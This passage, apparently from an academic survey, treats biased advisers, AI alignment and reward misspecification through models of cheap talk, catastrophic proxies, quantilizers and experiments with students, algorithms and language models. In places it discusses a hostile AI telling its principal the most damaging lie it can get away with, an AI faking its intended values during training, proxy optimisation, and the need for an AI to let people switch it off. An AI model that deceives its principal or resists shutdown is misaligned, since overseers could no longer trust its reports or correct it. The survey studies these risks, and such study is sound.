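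A hundred rounds of this reasoning lead to a principal who subtracts 1 from every report. This does no harm if the agent has added 1. But if the agent reports the state exactly, the principal's action is 1 too low, an error a hundred times the largest possible bias. Further rounds can make the error arbitrarily large.

When the bias is known, the two parties settle on a shared reading of each message in equilibrium. When it is uncertain, different people can stop at different points in the cycle of exaggeration and discounting. One employer reads "very good" in a job reference as high praise, and another as a polite warning. Referees who expect different readings choose different words, which makes the words still harder to interpret.

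Miura and Yamashita show that errors can be unlimited only if principals would differ in how they interpret a message and agents differ in the reaction they expect to it. If either difference is absent, the possible actions in any given state stay within a bounded range. So a principal who knows that the bias is either 0.02 or −0.02, with equal probability, does not face unlimited errors.

The theorem establishes what may happen but not how often it happens. It uses beliefs constructed for the purpose, in which people can be completely certain of things that are false. The errors can be unbounded only because the states are unbounded, and Miura and Yamashita say that a slightly weaker result holds when states and actions are bounded.

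A weaker result holds when everyone's beliefs come from one shared probability distribution. There is then an equilibrium in which the average error grows as ε shrinks. An agent with a bias adds an enormous multiple of it to the report, and the principal nearly always knows the bias and subtracts exactly the right amount. When ε is 0.01, the principal wrongly takes the report at face value about once in a million times. The action can then be wrong by as much as 9,900, so the average squared error overall is about 33. But the construction needs states spread evenly over the entire number line, which no true probability distribution allows, and there may be other equilibria with much smaller errors.

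Delegation avoids the whole problem, because an agent that sets the action itself misses the principal's ideal by at most ε, whatever anyone believes.

### How much to tell an AI that may be hostile

Handing over a decision to an agent is much riskier if the agent might want the opposite of what the principal wants. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2025) ask how much information to give an AI system that is either fully aligned with its principal or completely opposed.

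In their model, the principal decides which patients should have a risky treatment. Treating a patient is worth 1 if the patient needs it and -1 if not, and not treating is worth 0. The principal knows from past data what share of patients need treatment, but not which ones. The principal can give the AI further facts about the patients, such as the timing of their symptoms, but doesn't know how these facts relate to the need for treatment. The AI reports the relationship, and the principal treats every group in which at least half the patients reportedly need treatment.

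In Fudenberg and Liang's model, an aligned AI reports the truth, while a hostile AI tells the most harmful lie that is consistent with what the principal already knows, because the principal would detect any other lie. They compare the best case, in which the AI is aligned and the facts are as useful as possible, with the worst, in which the AI is hostile and the facts allow it to do the most harm.

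Suppose 30 percent of patients need treatment, and the principal reveals an attribute that 30 percent of them have. At best, those are exactly the patients who need treatment, and the principal gets 0.3. At worst, none of them need it, but a hostile AI reports that they all do, and the principal gets −0.3. The AI can't persuade the principal to treat the other 70 percent, because it would have to report that at least half of them need treatment. That would be at least 35 percent of all patients, more than the 30 percent known to need it.

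If the principal puts probability α on the worst case and the rest on the best case, its expected payoff from revealing the attribute is 0.3(1 − 2α). The principal should therefore reveal the attribute if α, the probability that the AI is hostile, is below one half, and otherwise reveal nothing. The expected loss from a possibly hostile AI is proportional to α. With α at 1 percent, the expected payoff falls from 0.3 to 0.294.

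A principal can limit the damage by choosing a rarer attribute. If it will accept mistreatment of at most 10 percent of patients, it should reveal only facts that single out at most 10 percent of them. This also limits the benefit from an aligned AI to 0.1.

The trade-off is worse when the existing data are less informative. Suppose 40 percent of patients need treatment and the principal reveals an attribute that 40 percent have. A hostile AI can then report that two thirds of the other 60 percent need treatment. This fits the known total, so the principal treats everyone in that 60 percent. In the worst case none of them need it and the principal gets −0.6, compared with 0.4 in the best case. If just under 20 percent of patients have the attribute, the AI cannot do this, and the principal gets about −0.2 in the worst case and 0.2 in the best. The principal should reveal the more common attribute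 if α is below one third and the rarer one if α is between one third and one half. Above one half, it should again reveal nothing.

Trust can shrink more gradually if the principal can also choose how strongly the facts might predict the need for treatment. Fudenberg and Liang find that, at intermediate levels of trust, the best facts can prove that a patient needs treatment but never that a patient doesn't. When 30 percent of patients need treatment, the share of patients these facts should single out stays at 30 percent until α reaches 0.35, then falls to about 16 percent at 0.5, 8 percent at 0.6, and zero at about 0.71.

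The model supports checking an AI's claims against reliable totals and asking how many cases each new piece of information would let the AI influence. Where trust is limited, the principal should reveal facts that identify small groups with a high need for treatment and keep the other patients in one large group. This advice suits an AI that is probably aligned but might be hostile. Fudenberg and Liang leave partial alignment for future work, so the advice may not apply to an AI whose goals are slightly wrong.

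## Small average error under strong optimisation

One of the best-known arguments in AI safety concerns an AI whose goals are slightly wrong. It goes back to *Value is Fragile* (2009), in which Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that a future will be almost worthless unless a detailed and reliable copy of human values shapes it. His main example is boredom. A mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might find the best experience and replay it forever. Another mind might want the feeling of having helped a friend but not care whether the friend existed. Yudkowsky claims that more than one such omission would be this damaging, but not that every omission would.

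Applied to an AI that gets its values from training, the argument has four premises:

1. Training leaves some error in the AI's values.
2. A powerful AI steers towards the outcomes that its own values rank highest.
3. Those tend to be the outcomes where the error is largest, because an outcome can reach the top of the ranking by being overrated.
4. Those outcomes are bad by the principal's values.

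If all four are true, approximate alignment is not enough. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, Joe Carlsmith finds a similar argument behind Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He describes it as the concern that an AI's motivations have to be "exactly right".

### How much error training leaves

Few people dispute that training leaves some error. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) lists three sources of it. A model may be unable to represent the objective exactly (approximation error), it learns from limited data (estimation error), and training may stop short of the best fit (optimisation error). The objective itself is usually only a stand-in for what the developer wants.

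Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, accepts that an AI's values will differ from human values but expects the difference to be small. Image models learned to produce human faces that almost never look obviously wrong, and more data makes the errors even smaller. If people also learn their values from examples, an AI's values might differ from a given person's by no more than another person's do. Grace makes an important exception for an AI that understands it is in training and pretends to have the intended values, because its real values could be almost anything.

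Carlsmith adds that language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they have concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in training. This makes their motivations more likely to involve those concepts, though Carlsmith still finds it plausible that the motivations are quite strange.

### Whether an AI pursues its favourite outcomes

The argument also depends on the AI searching widely for the outcomes that best meet its goals. Grace points out that a system can promote a goal without doing this. For example, a household robot that follows a huge number of "if this, then do that" rules could tidy the house reliably without ever looking for strange new ways to make houses tidier. If strong optimisers with slightly wrong goals cause serious damage, customers have a reason to buy weaker ones. But Grace expects the market to favour more optimisation than is good for society,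 because some of the damage falls on other people.

Carlsmith grants that an AI optimising extremely hard for slightly wrong long-term goals would lead to a nearly worthless world, but denies that anyone needs to build one. Developers could aim for an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power or deceive people. These refusals concern actions rather than distant outcomes, and they only have to work in the situations the AI actually meets. An image classifier can likewise be reliable enough to use even though it gets some odd images wrong that would never fool a person.

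This approach tolerates more error, but Carlsmith acknowledges its weaknesses. An AI with some long-term goals may look for harmful options that its refusals don't quite cover, and good behaviour may not carry over to new situations. Carlsmith considers it very dangerous to rely on such refusals in an AI that is smarter than people.

### Whether the favourites are mistakes

Whether strong optimisation leads an agent to pick options it greatly overvalues depends on how the agent's errors are distributed. Suppose the true values of the options follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the agent's errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 0.1. The option that the agent ranks highest will be worth, on average, about 99.5 percent as much as the true best, measured from the value of an average option. This holds whether the agent chooses among a hundred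 options or a billion, because nearly all of the chosen option's high score comes from real value and only a little from error.

Now suppose the agent scores 999 options in 1,000 perfectly and overrates the other by 10 points. The average error is only 0.01, compared with 0.08 in the first case. But an agent with 10,000 options will almost certainly choose one of the ten or so that it overrates. On average, that option is worth about 1.5, while the true best is worth 3.9.

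In the second case, the agent loses most of the benefit of its search, but the result is still better than an average option because the errors are unrelated to true value. The result is disastrous only if the agent overrates a terrible option.

### Whether the mistakes are disasters

Grace doubts that slight errors in values lead to anything terrible. People's values differ somewhat even after careful reflection, and the same person might reach different conclusions depending on how they reflected. If an AI's values lie within this range, a future under its control need not be worse than one under the control of another human. Grace also objects to the word "fragile", because Yudkowsky's examples remove a whole component of human values. Grace compares this to drawing a face without a nose, an error that image models rarely make.

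A budget example shows how much this distinction can matter. A principal divides money among ten equally important goods, and its payoff is the average of the logarithms of the amounts. The best plan spends 10 percent on each. Suppose the agent underrates one good, say novelty, so it spends too little on it and divides the rest equally among the other nine. The table expresses the principal's loss as the percentage budget cut that would do the same harm.

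| Share spent on novelty | Equivalent loss of budget |
|---|---|
| 10% | none |
| 9% | 0.06% |
| 5% | 2% |
| 1% | 13% |
| 0.1% | 31% |
| 0 | everything |

Underrating novelty by a tenth does almost no harm, and underrating it by half loses only 2 percent. Leaving it out is as bad as having no money. Yudkowsky's examples belong in the last row, while Grace expects the errors of trained systems to fall near the top.

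An error that is small in familiar situations may be large in unfamiliar ones. *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* (Grace, Young and Hart, 2024) gives the example of moral systems that all recommend giving to charity. At the extreme, a religious morality might have everyone sing songs of praise all day inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone, which the other systems would not recommend. A strong optimiser is more likely than a person to reach such extremes.

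### Catastrophic proxies

In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ask how accurate an agent's values must be to rule out disaster. In their model, a proxy is any value function that passes the developers' test of similarity to the principal's value function.

They define an optimiser as a rule that assigns a new probability to each possible state of the world, given a value function, the states' starting probabilities, and a number k for the optimiser's power. When k is 0, the probabilities stay the same. As k rises, the average value never falls, and the probability of getting a state within any given distance of the maximum value approaches 1. One example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which multiplies each state's probability by e^(k × value) and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

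A proxy is catastrophic if optimising it drives the principal's expected payoff to the lowest possible level as k grows, for every optimiser and every starting point. Cross and colleagues also define partial catastrophes, in which the payoff ends up no higher than some level η.

Their first theorem covers a world with N possible states and values between 0 and 1. The developers can guarantee only that the agent and principal disagree about at most a fraction β of the states. If the principal rates no state as perfect and is not indifferent between all of them, a catastrophic proxy can pass exactly when β is at least 1/N. The proof is short:

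1. If β is below 1/N, the two cannot disagree about even one state. The agent's values are then identical to the principal's, so they can't be catastrophic.
2. If β is at least 1/N, take the principal's values and change only the worst state's value, to 1. That state is now the agent's only favourite, and every optimiser ends up there.

Perfect states make the principal safer, because a proxy can be catastrophic only if it is wrong about all of them. If P states are perfect and the principal assigns at least three different values across states, the threshold rises to (P + 1)/N.

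Cross and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a railway junction where an AI controls two switches, one for each approaching train. If both trains turn, they crash.

| Setting of the switches | Principal's value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

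If all four settings start out equally likely, a Boltzmann optimiser with these values raises the probability of a crash from 25 percent to 70 percent at k = 10, and to 99 percent at k = 50. Here the agent is wrong about a quarter of the settings. With 20 switches there are more than a million settings, so an agent could make the same mistake while disagreeing with its principal about only one setting in a million.

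Cross and colleagues' second theorem covers a world whose state consists of n numbers between 0 and 1, such as the positions of many atoms. The agent and principal each assign every state a value from 0 to 1, and these values vary continuously across states. The developers guarantee that, for a randomly sampled state, the probability that the agent's and principal's values differ by more than α is below β. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic proxy exists however small α and β are. To build one, they copy the principal's value function and add a very thin spike that reaches 1 at the principal's worst state. A random sample will almost never land on the spike, but a strong optimiser will find it.

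These theorems prove only that such proxies exist. Cross and colleagues stress that the theorems don't show how likely training is to produce one, and that the function with the spike is not especially natural. Estimating that likelihood would require knowing how probable each value function is after training. Trained models seem biased towards simple functions, but what counts as simple depends on the language used to describe the functions, so this bias doesn't settle how likely such a proxy is.

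Limiting how steeply values can change is one way to exclude spikes. Suppose that moving every coordinate of the state by at most t changes each party's values by at most t. If their values differ by h at one state, they must differ by more than h/2 at every state within h/4 of it. For a test that samples all states equally, the largest gap is therefore at most the larger of 2α and 4β^(1/n), where n is the number of coordinates. With β at 0.001, the second figure is 0.004 for one coordinate and 0.4 for three. For ten it is about 2, which rules out nothing because no gap can exceed 1. Under this limit, a small average gap therefore helps bound the largest gap when the state has few coordinates, but hardly at all when it has many.

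None of this contradicts the 2e bound for an agent that acts alone, because e is the largest gap between the two payoffs at any outcome, and these proxies have a large gap at some outcome even though their average gap is small. Under a catastrophic proxy, the principal loses the full difference between its best and worst payoffs, so by that bound the largest gap must be at least half that difference. In the railway example, the largest gap is 1.

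### Missing attributes and wrong trade-offs

An older model shows how a bad outcome could become the agent's favourite without an arbitrary spike. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) assume that the principal cares about several attributes of the world, that limited resources force trade-offs between them, and that the agent's objective includes only some of these attributes.

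In their example, a company runs a system that recommends content. It values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and community well-being, and its payoff is the sum of the four. Their squares can add up to at most 100, so the payoff is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. Suppose the agent is told to increase only revenue and engagement. If these start at 2 each and the other two at about 6.8 each, the payoff starts at 17.6. As the agent shifts resources evenly from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement, the payoff rises to 20 and then falls. If no attribute can go below zero, the payoff ends at 14.1, with diversity and well-being both at zero.

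Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if such an agent settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective will be at its minimum. Otherwise the agent could lower a missing attribute further and use the freed resources for one in its objective. They also prove that the principal's payoff falls below any chosen level if a missing attribute can fall far enough. This result requires compactness, which roughly means that no attribute can move indefinitely far in either direction without breaking the resource limit or leaving the principal very badly off.

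Neth (2026) argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition fails to identify when optimising a proxy is harmful. In one example, the payoff is x + y, resources limit 2^x + 2^y to at most 20, and neither x nor y can go below zero. An agent that cares only about x ends up with x at about 4.25 and y at zero. The resulting payoff is lower than if both started at 3 but higher than if both started at 2, even though the example meets the condition in both cases. The condition also excludes every payoff function with a lowest possible value, although optimising a proxy can do harm there too.

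Neth proposes a simpler condition, which holds when some attribute missing from the proxy is above its minimum today and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. Fully optimising the proxy must then leave the principal worse off than doing nothing. The condition is plausible for large omissions, but it doesn't apply to an agent that gives every attribute slightly the wrong weight.

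Cross and colleagues extend the model to an agent that cares about all the right attributes and always wants more of each, but may trade them off differently than the principal does. Such an agent ends up on the frontier, where no attribute can increase unless another falls. They prove that for every point on the frontier, some agent of this kind prefers it to all others. A partial catastrophe is therefore possible exactly when some point on the frontier is worth η or less to the principal. For example, a restaurant's AI that cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction might maximise the former and let satisfaction fall to nothing.

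That agent's trade-offs would have to be very different from the owner's. Suppose the frontier is a quarter circle and the owner weights both attributes equally. If the agent gives one attribute 10 percent more weight than the other, the owner's payoff is 0.1 percent below its maximum. The shortfall is 5 percent if the agent gives one attribute twice the weight of the other, and 29 percent if it ignores one attribute.

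### Means treated as ends

Training could produce a more systematic error by rewarding an agent for steps towards a goal. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives an example with three states. In the common state, the principal gets nothing. An agent trying to leave it has a small probability ε at each step of reaching the instrumental goal, where the principal loses 1 per step. From there the agent can stay or move on to the terminal goal, which gives the principal a large reward M and leads back to the common state.

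Let ε be 0.01 and M be 100. A round trip takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Now suppose the agent's reward at the instrumental goal is 1 instead of −1, and its other rewards are correct. A round trip now earns it 101 in 102 steps, slightly less than 1 per step. Staying at the instrumental goal earns it 1 per step, so it stays there forever. The principal then loses 1 per step, the worst possible result.

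An error of 2 is small relative to a reward of 100, but larger than the whole range of the principal's average payoff per step, which runs from −1 to 0.97. The result is therefore consistent with the 2e bound. The error would also be easy to miss in a record of the agent's behaviour. An agent that keeps making round trips spends only one step in 102 at the instrumental goal, so the average error in that record is about 0.02 per step.

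Marklund and colleagues call this kind of error "conflation". The agent's reward mixes the true reward in each state with the state's value, which includes the rewards expected later. They prove that any fixed degree of conflation, however slight, leads to the worst result if M is large enough and ε is small enough. With the numbers above, a mixture with just over 2 percent value is enough.

Conflation rewards an agent for a state's value at every step it stays there, whereas potential shaping is harmless because it rewards the agent only for changes in value.

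Common methods of learning rewards from human choices can cause this. If Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream, she may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them but eat them for her health. The usual method shows people pairs of short clips of behaviour and assumes that they choose by what happens within each clip. If they also consider where each clip leads, the method treats promising states as rewarding in themselves. Marklund and colleagues prove that with enough single-step comparisons linking all the states, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant. An agent that optimises this learned reward in the three-state example with ε at 0.01 gets stuck whenever M is above about 1.01. With longer clips, the learned reward is a mixture of reward and value.

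Their theorem about slight conflation covers only the three-state example. They expect similar problems wherever an agent can rarely reach the most rewarding states but can often visit unrewarding states with good prospects. They leave a general proof for later work. They also doubt that real learned rewards are exact mixtures of this kind.

### What training and testing can establish

Whether developers can detect such errors depends on what their tests measure. Researchers have developed several measures of the distance between two reward functions, which put limits on how much worse an agent could do by optimising one when the other is correct. According to the survey *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), EPIC gives an upper limit on this loss, and a later measure called DARD improves the predictions by accounting for how the environment works. STARC gives both an upper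 and a lower limit, so a large STARC distance also guarantees that some loss is possible. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* reports that, in experiments, some versions of STARC track the worst-case loss slightly better than EPIC and DARD.

All these measures need the true reward function for comparison. Researchers have it in benchmark tasks, but developers have to learn human values because they don't have a complete record of them.

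In practice, developers measure a learned reward's average error on a sample of data. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a sufficiently low average error guarantees a low worst-case loss. But it also proves that, for any fixed level of average error, a reward function can meet that level and still lead to a large loss. This is mainly because optimisation changes which situations the agent encounters, so the agent may spend its time in situations that were rare in the data.

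The two results are compatible because how low the average error must be depends on the data. If every situation makes up at least a fraction c of the data, an average error of δ means an error of at most δ/c in any one situation. For a single choice among those situations, the 2e bound then limits the loss to 2δ/c. With a million equally common situations, guaranteeing a loss of at most 0.02 requires an average error of at most one in a hundred million.

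Random testing has the same problem. If a tester samples m states and finds no disagreement, the true disagreement rate is below about 3/m with 95 percent confidence. To get below the 1/N of Cross and colleagues' first theorem, the tester would need about three times as many samples as there are states, so it would be easier to check every state once. In a large world, random tests can therefore establish average closeness but not uniform closeness.

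Developers often use an apparently more practical test of a reward model: how well an agent performs after training alongside it. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, by McKinney, Duan and colleagues, shows that models that pass this test can also fail when researchers reuse them to train new agents from scratch. A new agent may explore situations that the first one never visited.

### What weaker optimisation changes

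When an agent optimises less strongly, the outcome depends more on its average error and less on its worst error. Cross and colleagues recommend research on designs such as the quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor introduced in 2016. A quantilizer chooses at random from the top fraction q of its options instead of taking the one it ranks highest.

Suppose again that an agent is right about 999 outcomes in 1,000. Those outcomes are worth 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 0.998. The remaining outcome is worth 0, but the agent rates it at 1.

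| Number of top outcomes the agent chooses from | Chance of the overrated outcome | Principal's loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0.998 |
| 10 | 10% | 0.103 |
| 45 | 2.2% | 0.043 |
| 100 | 1% | 0.058 |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.499 |

If the agent overrates a fraction δ of outcomes in this way, the loss is about q/2 + δ/q. The first term is the loss from choosing less selectively, and the second is the chance of picking an overrated outcome. The loss is smallest when q is about √(2δ), and it is then also about √(2δ). It therefore goes to zero as the average error does, but slowly. Making mistakes a hundred times rarer cuts the loss only to a tenth. If the agent instead always takes the outcome it rates highest, the loss stays near 1 as long as any overrated outcome remains.

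The benefit shrinks if the mistakes are very harmful. If the overrated outcome were worth −100 instead of 0, the agent would do best to choose at random from its top 449 outcomes, for a loss of about 0.45, compared with 0.60 if it chose at random from all of them. A quantilizer also offers little protection if disasters are common among the options it samples from.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training language models on human ratings, also stops short of full optimisation. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) models it as exponential tilting, the same operation as the Boltzmann optimiser, and shows that it can amplify errors in the learned reward. The size of this effect depends on the power k. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, tilting multiplies the probability of any output by at most e^k. With k at 3, an output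 with a probability of one in a million can rise to at most about 20 in a million.

Another approach is to stop optimising in time. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that in many environments, optimising an imperfect reward improves true performance up to a critical point and then lowers it. The paper derives a rule for stopping early that provably avoids the decline. Neth describes a less formal version, in which people let an AI optimise a proxy until they notice things getting worse, then switch it off and try a better proxy. This works only if the decline is gradual, people can tell that it is happening, and the AI lets them switch it off. Cross and colleagues' definition of an optimiser includes an agent that jumps straight to its favourite state, which would give people no warning before a disaster.

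## What people and AI systems do as biased advisers

In the traveller's dilemma, students who optimised imprecisely did far better than they would have in equilibrium when the bonus was small. Something similar might happen with advice. In the best equilibrium of the running example, an adviser with a small constant bias b lowers the principal's payoff by about b/3, but that figure assumes both parties reason exactly and expect each other to do so. In experiments, both people and language models have revealed more than the best equilibrium allows. Principals haven't always gained, because the extra information helps them only if they interpret it correctly.

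### Students as advisers

The best-known laboratory test comes from *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003). Later researchers usually cite the journal version, Cai and Wang (2006). The players were mostly undergraduates at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each round, an adviser saw a secret number (1, 3, 5, 7 or 9) and sent a message naming one of those numbers. Advisers who wanted to be vague could have the computer pick the number in the message at random from a set. The principal then chose an action from 1 to 9.

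A principal who matched the secret number earned 110 points, and a miss of size x reduced that by 10 times x^1.4. The adviser's payoff followed the same rule, but the adviser's target was the secret number plus the bias. No two students were paired more than once, and after each round both students in a pair saw the secret number, the message, the action and the payoffs.

The biases were 0.5, 1.2, 2 and 4, or about 0.06, 0.15, 0.25 and 0.5 of the range. Full honesty was an equilibrium at the smallest bias because the secret numbers were 2 apart. At the largest bias, babbling was the only equilibrium. The table compares the best equilibrium with what the students did. A correlation of 1 between the state and the message means the message revealed the state exactly.

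| Bias | State and message: equilibrium | Students | State and action: equilibrium | Students | Principal's loss: equilibrium | Students |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0 | 8.2 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 14.6 | 16.5 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 22.6 | 26.3 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 38.4 | 44.2 |

As the theory predicts, advisers revealed less when the bias was larger. At the three larger biases, their messages were more informative than in the best equilibrium. Principals still lost more than in equilibrium at every bias, though the difference at 1.2 is small enough to be due to chance. At a bias of 4, they would have done better to ignore the advice and always choose 5, which would have lost them 38.4 points on average. Even at the smallest bias, where honesty was an equilibrium, they lost about a fifth of what full information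 was worth to them.

The messages sent at a bias of 4 help explain this. In 44 percent of the cases where the message was "5", the secret number was 1, and in 29 percent it was 5. Many advisers had apparently added their bias to the secret number, while others had told the truth. A principal who knew these frequencies would have chosen 3.

Cai and Wang sorted the students by how many steps ahead they seemed to think. At the lowest level, advisers tell the truth and principals believe them. At the next level, advisers add the bias because they expect to be believed, and principals subtract it because they expect advisers to exaggerate. About three quarters of the students fitted one of the types in this sequence, but advisers were often paired with principals of a different type. If an honest adviser says "7" and the principal subtracts 4, the principal chooses 3, which is 4 too low. If an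 exaggerating adviser says "5" to a trusting principal, the action is 4 too high. The messages therefore contained plenty of information, but principals lost some of it by misinterpreting them. Cai and Wang found that a logit model, like the one that fitted the traveller's dilemma, also explained the communication fairly well.

Experience didn't bring the students closer to equilibrium. Cai and Wang found no clear trend over a session of 31 rounds at a bias of 4. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, had Taiwanese students play a five-state game and a simpler three-state version. These students also revealed more information than equilibrium predicts.

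People may fail to settle on partition equilibria partly because ordinary language doesn't suggest them. Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) note in *Strategic Information Transmission: A Survey of Experiments and Theoretical Foundations* that advisers could name the interval that contains the state, but that this isn't an obviously natural way to use words when interests conflict. Coordination can be hard even with identical payoffs. In one experiment the survey describes, players had to give meanings to symbols that started with none. With two equally likely states, about 80 percent were communicating perfectly by the sixtieth round, but with three states, players achieved perfect communication in only three of ten sessions.

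These results provide little evidence about very small biases. The smallest bias in Cai and Wang's experiment was 6 percent of the range, and only 70 of their observations were made at that bias. The secret numbers were also far enough apart to remove the temptation to lie, which is what makes a small bias harmful in theory.

### Two algorithms learning together

Computer simulations can run far longer than laboratory sessions. *Cheap Talking Algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2023) simulates two simple reinforcement-learning algorithms playing the running example with six possible states: 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. The agent had six messages to choose from, and the principal had eleven actions. Neither algorithm had any information about the rules of the game or the other algorithm.

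The agent's algorithm estimates the payoff from each message in each state, and the principal's algorithm estimates the payoff from each action after each message. After every round, each algorithm moves the relevant estimate a tenth of the way towards the payoff it just received. It usually chooses the option with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another, and the rate of experimentation gradually falls to zero. The algorithms typically converged within a million rounds. Condorelli and Furlan ran 1,000 simulations at each of 101 levels of bias from 0 to 0.5.

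Most runs ended at or very near a Nash equilibrium. The agent's messages became less informative as the bias grew, and conveyed nothing at biases above 0.3, where babbling was the only equilibrium. At biases between 0.1 and 0.3, the algorithms reached either the most informative equilibrium or the second most informative. They tended to reach the less informative of the two at biases where the agent was almost indifferent between them.

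The results at small biases are less encouraging. With states 0.2 apart, full honesty is an equilibrium for any bias up to 0.1, but the algorithms reached it only when the bias was almost zero. By a bias of about 0.05, they were already playing the equilibrium that is the best available just above 0.1. It has three messages, one for the state 0, one for 0.2 and 0.4, and one for the three highest states. The principal's loss is about 0.017, compared with zero under full honesty. This happens to be close to b/3, the loss that a bias of b = 0.05 would cause if the states formed a continuum.

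More experimentation brought the algorithms closer to the best equilibrium. The main pattern also held with different numbers of states, different state probabilities, and different rules for how payoffs fall with the size of a miss. Condorelli and Furlan point out that the algorithms don't behave like people, since students reveal more than the best equilibrium allows.

### An algorithm advising a principal who keeps up

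Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, used a similar learning algorithm for the agent, but their principal knows exactly how the agent is currently using each message and immediately chooses the best response. The model is meant for settings like a rental platform whose algorithm suggests prices to hosts, where the hosts work out what the suggestions mean faster than the algorithm changes.

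When the two parties have identical payoffs, this kind of learning eliminates babbling. Suppose the agent babbles, sending messages at random, but by chance sends one of them slightly more often when the state is 0.2. The principal then responds to that message with an action slightly closer to 0.2. This raises the agent's payoff from sending the message when the state is 0.2, so the agent sends it more often in that state, and the message becomes more informative. Calvano and colleagues prove that with 21 evenly spaced states, any stable outcome gives the parties at least 98 percent of the value of full information. This lower bound approaches 100 percent as the states become more finely spaced.

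The simulations reached between 98 and 99.7 percent honesty, but never full honesty, even when the agent started out honest. The agent's own experimentation causes this shortfall. Any message might be a random trial, so the principal keeps its action a little closer to the middle. The agent learns to compensate by exaggerating and ends up using the same message for several states near each end of the range. If experimentation fades very slowly, however, the agent nearly always reaches full honesty.

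With a bias, the agent's behaviour never settles down. Calvano and colleagues prove that no equilibrium is a stable outcome of the learning process once the bias exceeds half the gap between states, which is 0.025 with 21 states. In simulations with biases of 0.1 and 0.2, the agent used the same message for a group of high states and kept changing its messages for the lower ones:

1. At any moment, the agent uses nearly distinct messages for the lower states, so the principal can tell them apart.
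2. Because the agent wants a higher action, it learns to send the message that currently belongs to a higher state.
3. The principal notices at once and treats that message as a sign of a lower state than before, so the agent gains little and moves up again.
4. Eventually the agent stops using the lowest message except in random trials. The principal then learns nothing from it and responds with an action near 0.5. This suits the agent in states near the middle, so it starts using the message there, and the cycle continues.

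Calvano and colleagues compare this to an escalator. The meanings of the messages keep changing, but at each moment the messages convey a lot of information. At both levels of bias, the agent and the principal did better on average than they would in the best equilibrium.

The two studies' results probably differ mainly because their principals adapt at different speeds. Condorelli and Furlan's principal learns as slowly as the agent, so an exaggeration can benefit the agent for some time before the principal corrects for it. Their algorithms also eventually stop experimenting, which allows both to settle on plans that neither has reason to change. Calvano and colleagues' agent never stops experimenting completely, and their principal immediately reinterprets even rarely used messages, which gives the agent new reasons to change. Calvano and colleagues report similar results when the principal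 learns gradually, as long as it learns faster than the agent.

The best amount of experimentation also depends on whether the parties' interests conflict. Reducing experimentation slowly helped them reach full honesty when their payoffs were identical, but it lowered the agent's final payoff when there was a bias. A designer who doesn't know which case applies can't choose one setting that suits both.

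### Language models as advisers

Language models can already use words and numbers, so they can play the advice game without practice. Hasani Balyani and colleagues gave eight models the running example. The prompt stated the exact state, the bias, and either both payoff rules or a description of what each party wanted. Each model had to send the principal one short message. The researchers used 200 random states for each combination of model, bias and wording, and recorded 39,569 calls in all.

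The four older models, which answer without extended reasoning, were GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Llama-3.3-70B. The four reasoning models were GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi-K3. Llama broke the required format in 16 percent of its calls, so the researchers left it out of the combined results.

A statistical program, rather than a person or an AI model, played the principal. It learned from some of the messages how they related to the true states, then estimated the state from each remaining message. The researchers sorted the states and the estimates into 20 equal bins and measured how much the estimates revealed about the states, on a scale where 0 means no information and 1 means full information.

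| Bias | Intervals in the best equilibrium | Information in the best equilibrium | Information from the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | no limit | 1.000 | 0.996 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.529 | 0.960 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.327 | 0.907 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.221 | 0.852 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.183 | 0.815 |

The models revealed less as the bias grew, but always much more than they would in the best equilibrium. They mostly stated the true value plus their bias. At a bias of 0.01, 99.5 percent of the reported numbers were within 0.002 of that sum. Prompts that told the model to maximise its own payoff and prompts that stressed honesty produced almost the same results.

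Students at the second level of Cai and Wang's sequence added the bias to their messages, expecting the principal to believe them. As with the project manager, this isn't an equilibrium, because a principal who expects the added bias will discount the report. The models didn't exaggerate further in response, but they had no feedback from earlier rounds that might have led them to.

A principal's loss depends on how the principal uses the model's report. If the bias is 0.04 and the model always reports s + 0.04, a principal who believes the report chooses that number and loses 0.0016, the same as if the model had made the decision. A principal who knows the bias and subtracts it loses nothing. Both do much better than in the best equilibrium, where the loss is 0.0132.

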